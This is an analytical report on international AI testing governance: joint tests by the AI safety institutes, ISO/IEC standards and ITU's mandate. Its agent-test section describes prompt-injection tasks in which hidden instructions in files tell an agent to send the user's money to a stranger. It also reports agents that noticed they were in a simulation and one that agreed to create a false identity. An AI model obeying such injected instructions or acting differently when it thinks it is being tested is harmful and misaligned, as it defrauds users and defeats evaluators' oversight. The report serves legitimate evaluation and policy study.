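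China has a comparable body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose head co-led a November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference. In that report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern the most advanced AI and found most of them stronger on institutions than on technical evaluation. They want countries to coordinate safety evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it, which is close to the network's purpose.

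In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name as well. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By then the members had published three joint tests:

| | Pilot | Language test | Agent test |
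|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | Summary February 2025, full report June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models |
| Subject | School maths, reading, knowledge in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, hacking |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
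| Members involved | Ten, of which three tested the model | Ten | Nine, without the US |

### One benchmark, three scores

In a pilot in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download, on public benchmarks. They chose benchmarks that were already too easy for the best models because they wanted to learn how to test together.

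One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. The three teams used the same general method, showing the model eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step before answering. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. Its error rate was nearly three times as high in Singapore's test as in the American test.

The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they found two causes of the difference in their scores. They had used different programs to extract the final answer from the model's text, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning gets no marks, even if it was about to give the right answer. After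 the teams corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

Debugging could not remove one difference on the reading test, SQuAD 2.0. Some of its questions have no answer in the text, so the test also measures whether a model makes things up. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the words in the model's answer that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct words that it included). If the correct answer is "William of Normandy" and the model writes "King William of Normandy", precision is 75%, recall is 100%, and F1 is about 86%. A model that tends to elaborate will therefore lose points for answers that a human reader would accept.

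The American team spent extra time on its instructions to the model and scored 82.7%. Singapore, with basic instructions and four examples, scored 77.5%, and Britain, with basic instructions and no examples, scored 73.3%. Britain and the United States reported margins of error of less than half a point. These margins accounted for chance but not for the choice of instructions, which made a difference more than twenty times as large.

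None of the three scores is wrong. A government worried about misuse wants to know the best a model can do with skilled prompting, while a company buying a chatbot cares how it does with ordinary customers. A standard therefore has to specify which of these to measure, and then fix the instructions or at least require testers to publish them.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The language test, published less than three months later, examined whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. A full set had 699 prompts, so testing two models in ten languages could produce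 up to about 14,000 answers to grade.

Singapore ran the tests. Another language model graded the answers, and people who spoke each language checked the grades. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, but the share of acceptable answers stayed within roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to trick the models and strongest on intellectual property.

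*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers disagreed with them in several, especially Telugu and Farsi. In some languages, including Kiswahili and Malay, a model sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. An automated grader can easily mistake such an answer for a refusal.

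The translated prompts also had faults. Some kept English names, and others referred to Japanese media figures whom speakers of Farsi or Malay may not know. Vij and colleagues graded a single run per language after trial runs in a few languages gave consistent results. Most languages had only a few reviewers.

Members also tested Mistral Large's hacking skills, including on tasks translated into Japanese and Korean. This time they agreed on the instructions to the model beforehand, so they did not have to work out why their results differed, as they had in the pilot. But sharing methods can make mistakes harder to find. The faults in Singapore's set-up came to light in the pilot because three teams had worked separately and got different answers. If everyone uses the same software and settings, a mistake in them will affect every result equally, and there will be no discrepancy to notice.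 Thurnherr lists such a "research monoculture" among the risks of sharing too much.

### Agents and fraud

In the agent test, the models could act as well as talk. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools for things like sending email or moving money. The tasks came in three types:

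- The user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent reads contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent should finish the task and ignore the instruction.
- The request is harmless but vague or risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent should ask for clarification or leave the password out.

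The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. In the language test, the best results had reached about 99%, and even the weakest category had done better than the agents. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed. A score of 46% on 156 tasks also has a margin of error of about eight points.

A more serious problem is that the pass rate combines competence with safety. An agent could fail by leaking the password or by being unable to operate its tools on a harmless task. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, and some of these failures came from faulty translations or tools. Seah and colleagues also calculated the pass rate out of all tasks, including those the reviewers had marked as impossible to judge. A low pass rate therefore does not mean that the agent was dangerous, and a more competent agent could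 score higher without being any better behaved.

Two other language models graded the agents and disagreed with the human reviewers more often than the grader in the language test had. One disagreed in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The models were usually too lenient. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the graders classified the request as harmless. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

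The simulated tools also caused problems. A fake search tool for GitHub, a code-sharing site, did not support the site's usual search commands, so agents that knew the real tool made errors. Some agents realized they were in a simulation. One agreed to create a false identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number, then added that people should use such simulations responsibly. The test can't show whether that agent would have done the same for a real fraudster.

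### Hacking puzzles with missing files

For the other half of the agent test, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two openly released models on hacking puzzles that require finding a hidden piece of text. They gave the models ten attempts at each of 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode, then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of benchmark affected the results more than any setting did. In one set of runs, the better model solved about 68% of the Intercode puzzles and 10% of the Cybench ones. New instructions made no significant difference. Doubling the amount of text the models could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra solutions. The testers also removed the tool for running Python, but they left Python installed on the machine, and the agents ran it from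 the command line.

Each model solved about half the Intercode puzzles (49% for one and 57% for the other) on some attempts but not on others. A tester who allows one attempt per puzzle will get a different list of solved puzzles each time. The testers found that the uncertainty in the overall score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a standard could adopt five attempts as a practical rule. They ran each fraud task in the same exercise once.

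Some of the puzzles were broken. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the agents were instructed to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another needed a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, and all 20 attempts by the two models failed. The institutes had taken these puzzles from published benchmarks, so other testers may well have counted the same faults as model failures.

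The report is inconsistent about the effect of "temperature", a setting for how random a model's output is. In the analysis, the first model got worse at higher temperature and the second was hardly affected, but the closing recommendations swap the two models.

### Who ran the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did, based on the published reports. A member can write questions or check translations without ever running a model, which matters if it later wants to repeat the test alone.

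| Member | Joint tests in which it is known to have run models |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Singapore | All three |
| Australia | Language test, agent test |
| United States | Pilot |
| Japan | Language test |
| France, South Korea, EU AI Office | Agent test |
| Canada, Kenya | None |

Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks for the agent test on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. These were among the few tasks that did not come from public benchmarks. But Singapore ran them and set the scoring method, and the automated graders were particularly unreliable in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no sign that Kenya could have rerun the tasks itself afterwards.

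Canada's position was similar, so money can't be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that either country may have chosen its role, and that the reports may leave out some of what smaller participants did. Still, a member that only writes tasks, translates them and checks grades gets little practice in running a test by itself.

Adan and colleagues found no joint test after July 2025.

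### Software and guidance

The institutes' most practical product is software. The British institute developed Inspect, a free tool that runs a model through a set of tests, records everything it does and scores the results. Singapore's Moonshot is similar, and both include many public benchmarks. The British institute also wrote HiBayES, a statistical tool that the testers used to separate the effects of the settings in the hacking puzzles. CAISI published its own version of Cybench, which the network used in the agent test.

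Written guidance came later, in early 2026, when CAISI published a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff at companies and testing firms. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and warns that automated tests suit stable tasks with checkable answers better than subjective ones. Separate NIST guidance covers the statistics of benchmark results, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*.

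After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members listed eight points of agreement, which UK AISI published in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, they agreed that testers should set a clear objective and publish enough detail for others to repeat the test. They could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be.

They turned this into a guidance document in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It builds on the American draft and is for outside firms that test models on behalf of governments and companies. A firm following it would work roughly like this:

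1. Write down why it is testing and exactly what ability it wants to measure.
2. Look through existing benchmarks, read some of the questions, and reject any that are too easy, too small or likely to have been in the model's training data.
3. Score all models in the same way, but decide whether to give them identical instructions or to tune the instructions to each model.
4. Try to get the model's best performance if that is the aim, and record every change.
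5. Compare the automated grader with human judgement on a representative sample of answers.
6. Run the test, keep logs and look for technical faults.

Most of this advice addresses problems that arose in the joint tests. A tester who followed the last step would probably have found the misnamed file.

However, the network left out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether it helps people do harmful things. It also left out building new tests and interpreting results, so the guidance doesn't help a buyer decide whether a score of 70% is good enough. The two firms that chose different chatbots for a city's helpline under ITU's framework could still choose different ones under this guidance, although each would have written down its reasons.

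Individual members have covered some of the gaps. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's institute has written about testing whole products instead of models alone, and France's has written about what to test on a limited budget. Canada's institute sets out general principles for reporting results in the Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, and accepts that testers should withhold some details, such as test questions about biological weapons. The network plans to deal with AI agents next.

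### Users

Developers use the institutes' work more than regulators do. OpenAI submitted o1 for testing, and METR, an independent organization that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, moved its own tests to the Inspect software. Anyone can check such software by running it, and adopting it saves testers months of work, so it has spread without any government requiring it.

The guidance has a weaker record, though it is only a few months old. The Australian government republished it on 24 July in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), for organizations that assess models. No regulator seems to require it. The nearest thing to a legal requirement is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The network notes in its guidance that the code requires evaluations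 to be valid and reproducible. The AI Office belongs to the network and supervises these developers, so the network's methods could gain legal weight in Europe first.

The British institute has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as "safe" (quoted in Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). A car authority can refuse to approve a car that hits the test dummy, but the institutes have no equivalent test for a chatbot, and none except the AI Office has the power to act on one.

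### Speed against legitimacy

Supporters argue that the institutes are better placed than formal standards bodies to write tests for advanced AI. The institutes have engineers, some have seen models before release, and they don't need nearly two hundred governments to agree. Critics answer that a handful of mostly rich countries should not set rules for everyone. Adan and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Araujo, Fort and Guest, say that the first institutes concentrated the capacity to evaluate AI in a few high-income countries.

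The institutes appear to work faster than ITU. They planned, ran and published the pilot in about two months, and the guidance came out seven months after the San Diego meeting. ITU needed 28 months for its general framework on foundation models. The institutes are fast partly because outsiders have no right to object and the results are not binding. Their pace has also depended on political attention. The first two tests came out just before or during international meetings, and the network has published none in the 16 months since July 2025.

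The institutes' claim to expertise holds up fairly well. Their joint tests contained mistakes, but the institutes found most of them and published them, with figures. There is no comparable public record of anyone trying out ITU's standards for foundation models.

Legitimacy is harder to judge, because the ITU's advantage is partly theoretical. Any of its 194 member states can object to a draft, but Chinese organizations alone wrote its standards for foundation models, and other member states mostly stayed silent. Ten named members back the guidance from the network of AI safety institutes. A developer in California has more reason to trust a method that the American and British institutes have tried than one whose drafts only ITU members can read.

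Formal bodies have an advantage in trade law that the network can't easily match. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, governments must base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, and a body counts as international only if all WTO members can join. A network of ten would struggle to qualify. The institutes have issued no formal standards, although some have sent staff to ITU workshops on AI testing. A country that wanted to write the network's methods into law would be better able to defend that law in a trade dispute if a body such as ISO had adopted the methods first.

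Changes of government are a further weakness. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, ending developers' reporting duties. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recounts this and describes developers' remaining safety efforts as "voluntary and company-dependent". Britain announced in February 2025 that its institute would concentrate on security and would not work on bias. The American centre stayed in the network and hosted the San Diego meeting, but CAISI (2026) said publicly in February that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. National delegates also advocate for their countries' interests at ITU and in the vehicle forum, but CAISI grades models as well. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it could download without the company's cooperation, and a Chinese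 reader had little reason to regard CAISI as a neutral examiner.

These objections matter less while the institutes only publish advice, but Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of institutes would audit the largest models and could order a developer to pause. The network would need China to take part, since it has several of the leading developers. It would also need legal access to models in every member country, which most institutes lack even at home.

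## ITU's joint work on AI testing with ISO, IEC and the institutes

A test that the institutes have tried out would carry more weight in law and trade if a formal standards body adopted it, and ISO and IEC are the most likely to do so. Neither is part of the United Nations. Companies take part in their work through national members, such as BSI, which represents Britain in ISO. ISO and IEC run joint committees on information technology, one of which, SC 42, has covered AI since 2017.

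SC 42 first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). An American chairs it and the American member, ANSI, runs its secretariat, but in November 2024 people from eleven countries, including China, Japan, France and South Africa, led its working groups. It had published six standards by December 2020, by ISO's count at the time, and 45 by April 2026, according to iTeh's catalogue page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*.

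The organizers of SC 42's April 2026 meeting in Singapore expected more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies, including those of the United States, Britain and China. SC 42 is one of the few places where Chinese and Western experts negotiate the same text on testing AI.

### The 42119 series

SC 42 writes its testing standards with the ISO/IEC committee on software engineering. The main series is ISO/IEC 42119:

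| Part | Subject | Start | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Proposed spring 2021 | Published November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation | Registered November 2022 | Second final draft, February 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | Registered April 2025 | In drafting |
| 8 | Generative AI that answers text with text | Begun September 2025 | Working group draft, June 2026 |

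Part 2 covers how to apply ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series on software testing, to AI. The tester starts from the risks of the system and chooses test techniques to match. Part 2 has 34 pages and costs CHF 159, according to ISO (2025). Users also need the older series, which ISO sells separately, whereas ITU's Recommendations are free.

Part 3 has had the most difficulty. SC 42 agreed to put the project to a vote in April 2022, and Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 17847*, a catalogue entry under the project's old number, dates its registration to 10 November 2022. The final draft went back to the committee in October 2025, according to iTeh's *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3* (2025). A second version reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026, but ANSI's *ISO/IEC FDIS DTS 42119-3.2:2026* (2026) still offered it as a draft in August, 45 months after registration. By comparison, ITU's general framework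 on foundation models took 28 months.

All four parts are technical specifications, which ISO and IEC use for subjects they consider too immature for a full standard.

SC 42 has moved faster on standards for how companies manage AI. It approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, in October 2020, and ISO published the standard in December 2023. Auditors can certify a company against it, and Singapore has a national programme to accredit those auditors. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for handling AI risks but does not include a score for any product.

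### From the joint tests to part 8

Part 8 is the clearest case of the institutes' work reaching a formal standards body. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* reproduces the proposal, which refers to the institutes' joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025 and to their software, Inspect and Moonshot. The proposal covers red teaming, in which people or other models try to make a system misbehave, and how that relates to benchmarks. It also covers interpreting and documenting the results.

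Singapore has promoted the project. Its institute helped lead all three joint tests, and the standard builds on the country's testing toolkits, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). The network's findings reached SC 42 largely because Singapore was active in both.

The proposal deliberately leaves out numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts, so two firms could both report that they followed the standard after running very different tests. If one firm tests a chatbot's safeguards with 50 prompts and gets no harmful answers, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6% on such prompts. If another gets no harmful answers from 1,000 prompts, the failure rate could be up to about 0.3%.

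There is a case for leaving numbers out of the standard, because the right number depends on the risk and a figure fixed in 2026 may be outdated by the time the standard is published. But much of what the institutes learned from their joint tests concerned such details, including how much text to let a model write and how many attempts to allow at each puzzle. If the standard omits them, somebody has to publish them elsewhere and keep them current, which the institutes could do in a companion document.

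### The database, the summits and the Seoul Statement

On AI testing, ITU, ISO and IEC have mostly shared information and issued joint statements.

In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that called for an exchange of information on AI standards. The next month ITU, ISO and IEC proposed a database at their first International AI Standards Summit, in New Delhi. ITU launched it as the AI Standards Exchange Database on 11 July 2025 with over 700 entries. By March 2026 it had more than 800, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). It covers documents from the three organizations and several other bodies, including IEEE and, more recently, the European body ETSI.

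Users can search the database by industry, application or the human activity that the AI automates, and the results include drafts. The database holds descriptions and links, so users still have to download or buy each document from its publisher. A health ministry could use it to find documents on medical AI. But ITU lists no field for whether a document contains test data or a pass mark, so the ministry would have to read them all to find out which ones it could use for testing.

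Standards bodies submit their entries voluntarily, and nobody commits to using the documents. ITU promised to add training based on the standards, but a 2026 ITU briefing for member states still listed the training as "coming in 2026".

The second summit took place in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) gave the attendance on the first day as over 300 people from 65 countries. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) later put it at about 270 from 49. In the Seoul Statement, ITU, ISO and IEC made four commitments:

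- to take account of how AI affects people and society when they write standards
- to deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights interact
- to strengthen an inclusive community that develops and applies AI standards
- to work more closely with companies and governments on training

Only the three organizations made these promises, and none of the promises has a deadline, a budget or a way to tell whether it has been kept. The statement says that conformity assessment (checking that a product meets a standard) reinforces standards, but it does not mention testing. Delegates may still get some use from citing it when a committee ignores a draft's effects on people outside the industry.

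### The 2025 workshops on testing

ITU addressed AI testing directly in July 2025, in two workshops at AI for Good, its annual conference in Geneva. The first opened with research talks. Speakers from Princeton discussed self-driving cars and argued that an AI system has to perform reliably on data unlike its training data. Berkeley researchers presented ways to attack language models. TNO, a Dutch research organization, is building a framework for the Dutch government to assess the security of AI systems, and had found a lack of open tools for this work.

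The fourth presentation, from Atlas Computing, described a research concept in which chips in data centres would enforce AI rules agreed on by several countries. The countries could update the rules through an encrypted channel without replacing the hardware.

In its account of a second session, on international cooperation, ITU compared buying an AI system to buying a car from a dealer who says it is very fast and very safe but gives no figures. Buyers of chatbots struggle to write quality requirements into a tender because there is no agreed way to measure quality. ITU suggested a "quality index" for each use, a set of indicators that would let buyers compare products and developers decide when a system is good enough to release. The index would go further than ITU's Recommendations on foundation models, which set no threshold for release.

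Participants also noted that developers update models weekly, so a yearly certificate is soon out of date. They wanted a single open glossary because the vocabularies of ISO, ITU and other bodies only partly overlap.

The second workshop, on 9 July, split the audience into three groups. The capacity-building group reported confusing terminology, large regional differences in the ability to run tests, and unequal access to models. The standards group wanted agreement on test environments, data and reproducibility. It also wanted to cover misuse, including the risks where AI meets cybersecurity and biology, which ITU's product tests leave out. It proposed writing technical reports that map existing standards and holding early discussions, possibly in an ITU focus group. The institutions group asked for faster governance, better information-sharing, and international organizations that complement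 rather than duplicate each other's work.

The participants agreed to keep talking and work towards technical reports on subjects such as test environments, protocols and risk management. ITU added that it "could play a leading role" in bringing the parties together. The published outcomes do not specify who would write the reports, when, or with what funding.

### What followed

ITU held another workshop a year later, on 10 July 2026, on AI benchmarking and AI-powered testing. The outcomes went to Study Group 11, which handles signalling and testing in telecoms networks, in a document that only ITU-T account holders can open (ITU, 2026).

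*Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026) is the best public account of this work. It comes from RCC, an organization of communications authorities in Russia and other former Soviet states. It lists three themes, two of which, AI-driven testing processes and the automatic writing of test scripts, concern using AI to test other things. The third is benchmarking and monitoring AI models so that operators notice when performance declines. That theme fits the monitoring standard for telecoms networks that ITU approved in January 2026, but it has little to do with misuse or a quality index for chatbots.

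RCC's speakers described a Central Asian "sandbox", or trial environment, for AI benchmarking that RCC is setting up with two Russian universities. RCC names only its own speakers, so experts from the institutes or SC 42 may also have taken part.

Study Group 17, the security group, has come closer to what the 2025 participants proposed. By January 2026 it had opened a work item for a technical report on security evaluation methods for AI agents, according to ITU's *LS/i on SG17 new work item XSTR.sem-AIA* (2026). It has also created a focus group on trust and identity for AI agents. The focus group's tasks include security criteria and benchmarks for assessing agents continuously, which would address the problem of stale certificates. CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* lists the group's first meeting for November 2026 in Paris and its second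 for January 2027.

### A division of labour

Several proposals from the past two years fit together into one arrangement. The institutes would invent tests and try them out, ISO and IEC would turn the good ones into standards, and ITU and other UN bodies would spread the standards and train people to use them.

Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) covers the first two steps. Fort argued that the institutes could do the research behind standards and advise the formal bodies, or issue standards themselves under the right circumstances. Standards would develop on several tracks at once, and the institutes would play a central role in keeping them consistent. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Araujo, Fort and Guest similarly expected the institutes to contribute mainly speed, money and expertise. The UN's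 part resembles the role ITU proposed for itself in 2025, which included providing training and promoting standards.

The arrangement makes good sense because the institutes have engineers, SC 42 has both American and Chinese members, and many ITU member states have no one who can test an AI system.

The institutes did their share of the work at least until July 2025, when they published their last joint test. ISO and IEC have started their share with part 8. But if part 8 takes as long as part 3 already has, it will come out in mid-2029, and developers will have replaced the models in the joint tests many times by then.

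The third step has produced less. In 2025 ITU ran workshops on AI technology and standards in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia with Japanese funding, and trained 253 people from 16 countries. This is useful groundwork, but ITU does not mention training in how to run a test. The standards bodies are also doing some of the spreading themselves. Alongside the Singapore meeting, ISO planned a workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries, and Singapore arranged training for Southeast Asian countries with ANSI.

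Besides spreading other organizations' standards, ITU writes its own tests for foundation models in Study Group 21, whose members have no reason to stop. ITU and ISO/IEC take little account of each other's work, even though ITU has formal liaison status at SC 42. Enterprise Singapore called part 8 the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI, although ITU had approved its benchmark standard for foundation models 13 months earlier. The proposal for part 8 cites more than a dozen ISO/IEC documents and none from ITU. A joint team like the one that wrote H.264 would be the obvious remedy, but the Chinese organizations behind ITU's texts would then have to reopen finished work.

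Another obstacle is that few people can do this work. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, from the American think tank CSIS, points out that the G7, the UN, the OECD, ISO and others all compete for the time of a small group of government staff with expertise in AI safety. Standards meetings also take engineers away from testing models.

Training also costs money. In March 2026 ITU's secretariat told its Council, the group of member states that oversees ITU's work between conferences, that it had asked for additional funding for its AI activities. Openly released models would be enough for trainees to practise on during a course, but the new testers would still have no access to the unreleased models that the British and American institutes have examined.

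## What governments will let ITU and WHO do on AI

ITU's staff can propose work and ask for money, but its member states set its mandate. They do this mainly at the plenipotentiary conference, held every four years, and at the standardization assembly, which sets the work of ITU-T's study groups.

### Two resolutions about telecommunications

ITU member states adopted their first plenipotentiary resolution on AI, *Resolution 214*, in Bucharest in 2022. It combined a European draft with Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022). Nearly every instruction in the resolution is tied to information and communication technologies (ICTs). ITU should use AI to make networks more efficient and build networks that can support AI. The resolution does not mention testing AI systems. It notes that UNESCO, the OECD, and ISO and IEC's joint committee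 are already working on AI, and it recognizes WHO's role in e-health.

Two years later, Australia, Canada and the United States (2024) proposed a companion text for ITU-T. The assembly in New Delhi adopted a version of it as ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), which comes closer to evaluation. Under it, study groups that apply AI to telecommunications may write "assessment procedures" as well as Recommendations, on topics such as energy use, reliability and security. They should also review their AI texts periodically, which is a sensible rule for tests that go out of date.

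This mandate covers a test for software that predicts faults in a phone network, as well as the benchmark for generative AI in telecoms that Study Group 13 is drafting. It does not cover a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

It is less clear whether the F.748 tests for foundation models count as telecom or ICT work. The term "ICTs" is loose enough to include a chatbot that people reach over the internet. Neither resolution forbids other work on AI, and a study group largely decides whether a new item belongs in its field. Chinese organizations could therefore write general tests of foundation models at ITU, even though American and Canadian drafters had tied its AI work to telecoms.

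ITU's secretariat also interprets its mandate broadly. In 2025 it counted more than 100 AI activities across the organization, including an advice service for farmers in Lesotho and planned AI clubs for schoolchildren in five African countries. Resolution 214 supports some of these activities because it directs ITU to work with other UN agencies on uses of AI for development.

### What changed in Doha

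ITU's plenipotentiary conference of 9 to 27 November 2026 was the first chance to revise Resolution 214. There were six proposals to do so, including one from the African states, one from the Arab states, and a joint one from China, India and Viet Nam. The American proposal went furthest. According to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a CircleID article by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, it would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. Rutkowski opposed it and described the other five as modest.

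Changing the wording to "super intelligence" would have made it unclear whether the resolution covered the software that runs phone networks, because the term usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The ban would have mattered more for testing. Although a benchmark is not regulation, regulators can use one, so any member that disliked a proposed test could have argued that it supported regulation.

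The conference ended in consensus. Of ITU's 194 member states, 179 took part and 158 signed the Final Acts, the collected decisions. Only authorized ITU users can open the provisional version, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The public therefore has only a summary of the AI text.

*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the agreed priorities. On AI, members want to promote secure and interoperable use, support international standards "for more efficient, resilient information and communication technologies", and help developing countries build skills. These priorities are close to the existing mandate. The summary mentions standards only in connection with ICTs and does not mention evaluating general AI systems. It also mentions no ban on governance work. This most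 likely means that ITU may keep testing AI in telecoms but has received no clear instruction to test AI in general.

Even if ITU had a wider mandate, its approval rules would limit what it could do. A test for dangerous capabilities would belong on the slower, traditional route, where a study group can approve a text only if no member state at the meeting opposes it. The United States, China, Russia or any other member could therefore block such a test without changing any resolution.

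### The facial recognition drafts

A dispute over surveillance is a major source of American distrust of ITU's work on AI. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported on leaked documents in which the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. One draft covered storing facial details such as race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, and suggested uses including police checks of people in public places and confirming that employees had turned up for work.

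Critics said that drafts like these went beyond technical specifications to recommend policies. Article 19, a free expression group, pointed out that experts on human rights and data protection were generally absent from the meetings where members wrote the standards. Global Partners Digital, another campaign group, said that African states tended to accept what China and ITU put forward because they lacked the resources to develop their own standards.

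The companies' defenders could fairly reply that ITU standards are voluntary, that any member could object, and that common formats let a city buy cameras from one supplier and software from another. But these points don't answer the complaint about who took part in the discussions.

It is unclear how much the standards mattered in practice. ITU approved requirements for intelligent video surveillance as early as 2015, and more texts on video surveillance after the dispute. Outsiders cannot easily establish what happened to the facial recognition draft, because only members can read working documents. In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counted 63 countries using AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies, so the market existed before the disputed drafts were finished. But these sales are not evidence that any government bought a system because it met an ITU standard,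 and no law or tender that relies on one of these texts seems to have come to light.

The dispute was about data and uses, and a test of accuracy already existed elsewhere. In the same month, the American standards institute NIST published results for 189 facial recognition algorithms from 99 developers, some of them Chinese, tested on more than 18 million images from US government collections. Many algorithms wrongly matched two people 10 to 100 times more often when they were Asian or African American than when they were white. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not show this gap for Asian faces. Unlike ITU, NIST had a large private test set, staff to run the test, and developers who submitted their products because customers paid attention to the rankings.

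The Trump administration still cites the episode, complaining in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that some international efforts had been "influenced by Chinese companies attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance". But limiting ITU to telecoms would not have stopped those drafts, because networked cameras are ICTs by any definition. The narrow mandate covers them better than it covers chatbots. A ban on ethics work would also have prevented the kind of review the critics wanted.

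### The United States and China

The Trump administration opposes international control of AI but has not withdrawn from ITU. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". ITU was not among the 66 international organizations that President Trump ordered the United States to leave in January 2026.

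ITU is useful to the United States for reasons that have little to do with AI. It coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, which American companies need. Its secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is also American. The US government campaigned for her in 2022, and the business association USCIB supported her. She beat a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25. In Doha she won a second term with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*, 2026).

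The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) also asked for no change to ITU's treaties, the constitution and the convention, on the grounds that members could adjust ITU's direction by more flexible means. The US proposal on Resolution 214 was one such adjustment. A government that wants ITU to have a narrow remit and a leader it trusts has good reason to remain a member.

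China prefers to discuss AI governance in the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks within the UN framework on a new international institution for AI. Its action plan of July 2025 gave ITU, ISO and IEC a role in standards. China, like every UN member, can take part in UN bodies, but it is outside the network of AI safety institutes. It also has more allies in the UN, among developing countries, than it would have in a group of rich countries.

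China's commitment to the UN has limits, though. In the same month as the action plan, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. The United States has likewise supported UN bodies for decades while setting up its own alongside them.

The two countries have sometimes supported the same texts. Resolution 101 cites two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, an American one on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on building AI capacity. Each country backed the other's resolution. However, those resolutions stated general aims, and it is much harder to agree on a test that one country's companies might fail.

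### Europe, developing countries and the Internet Society

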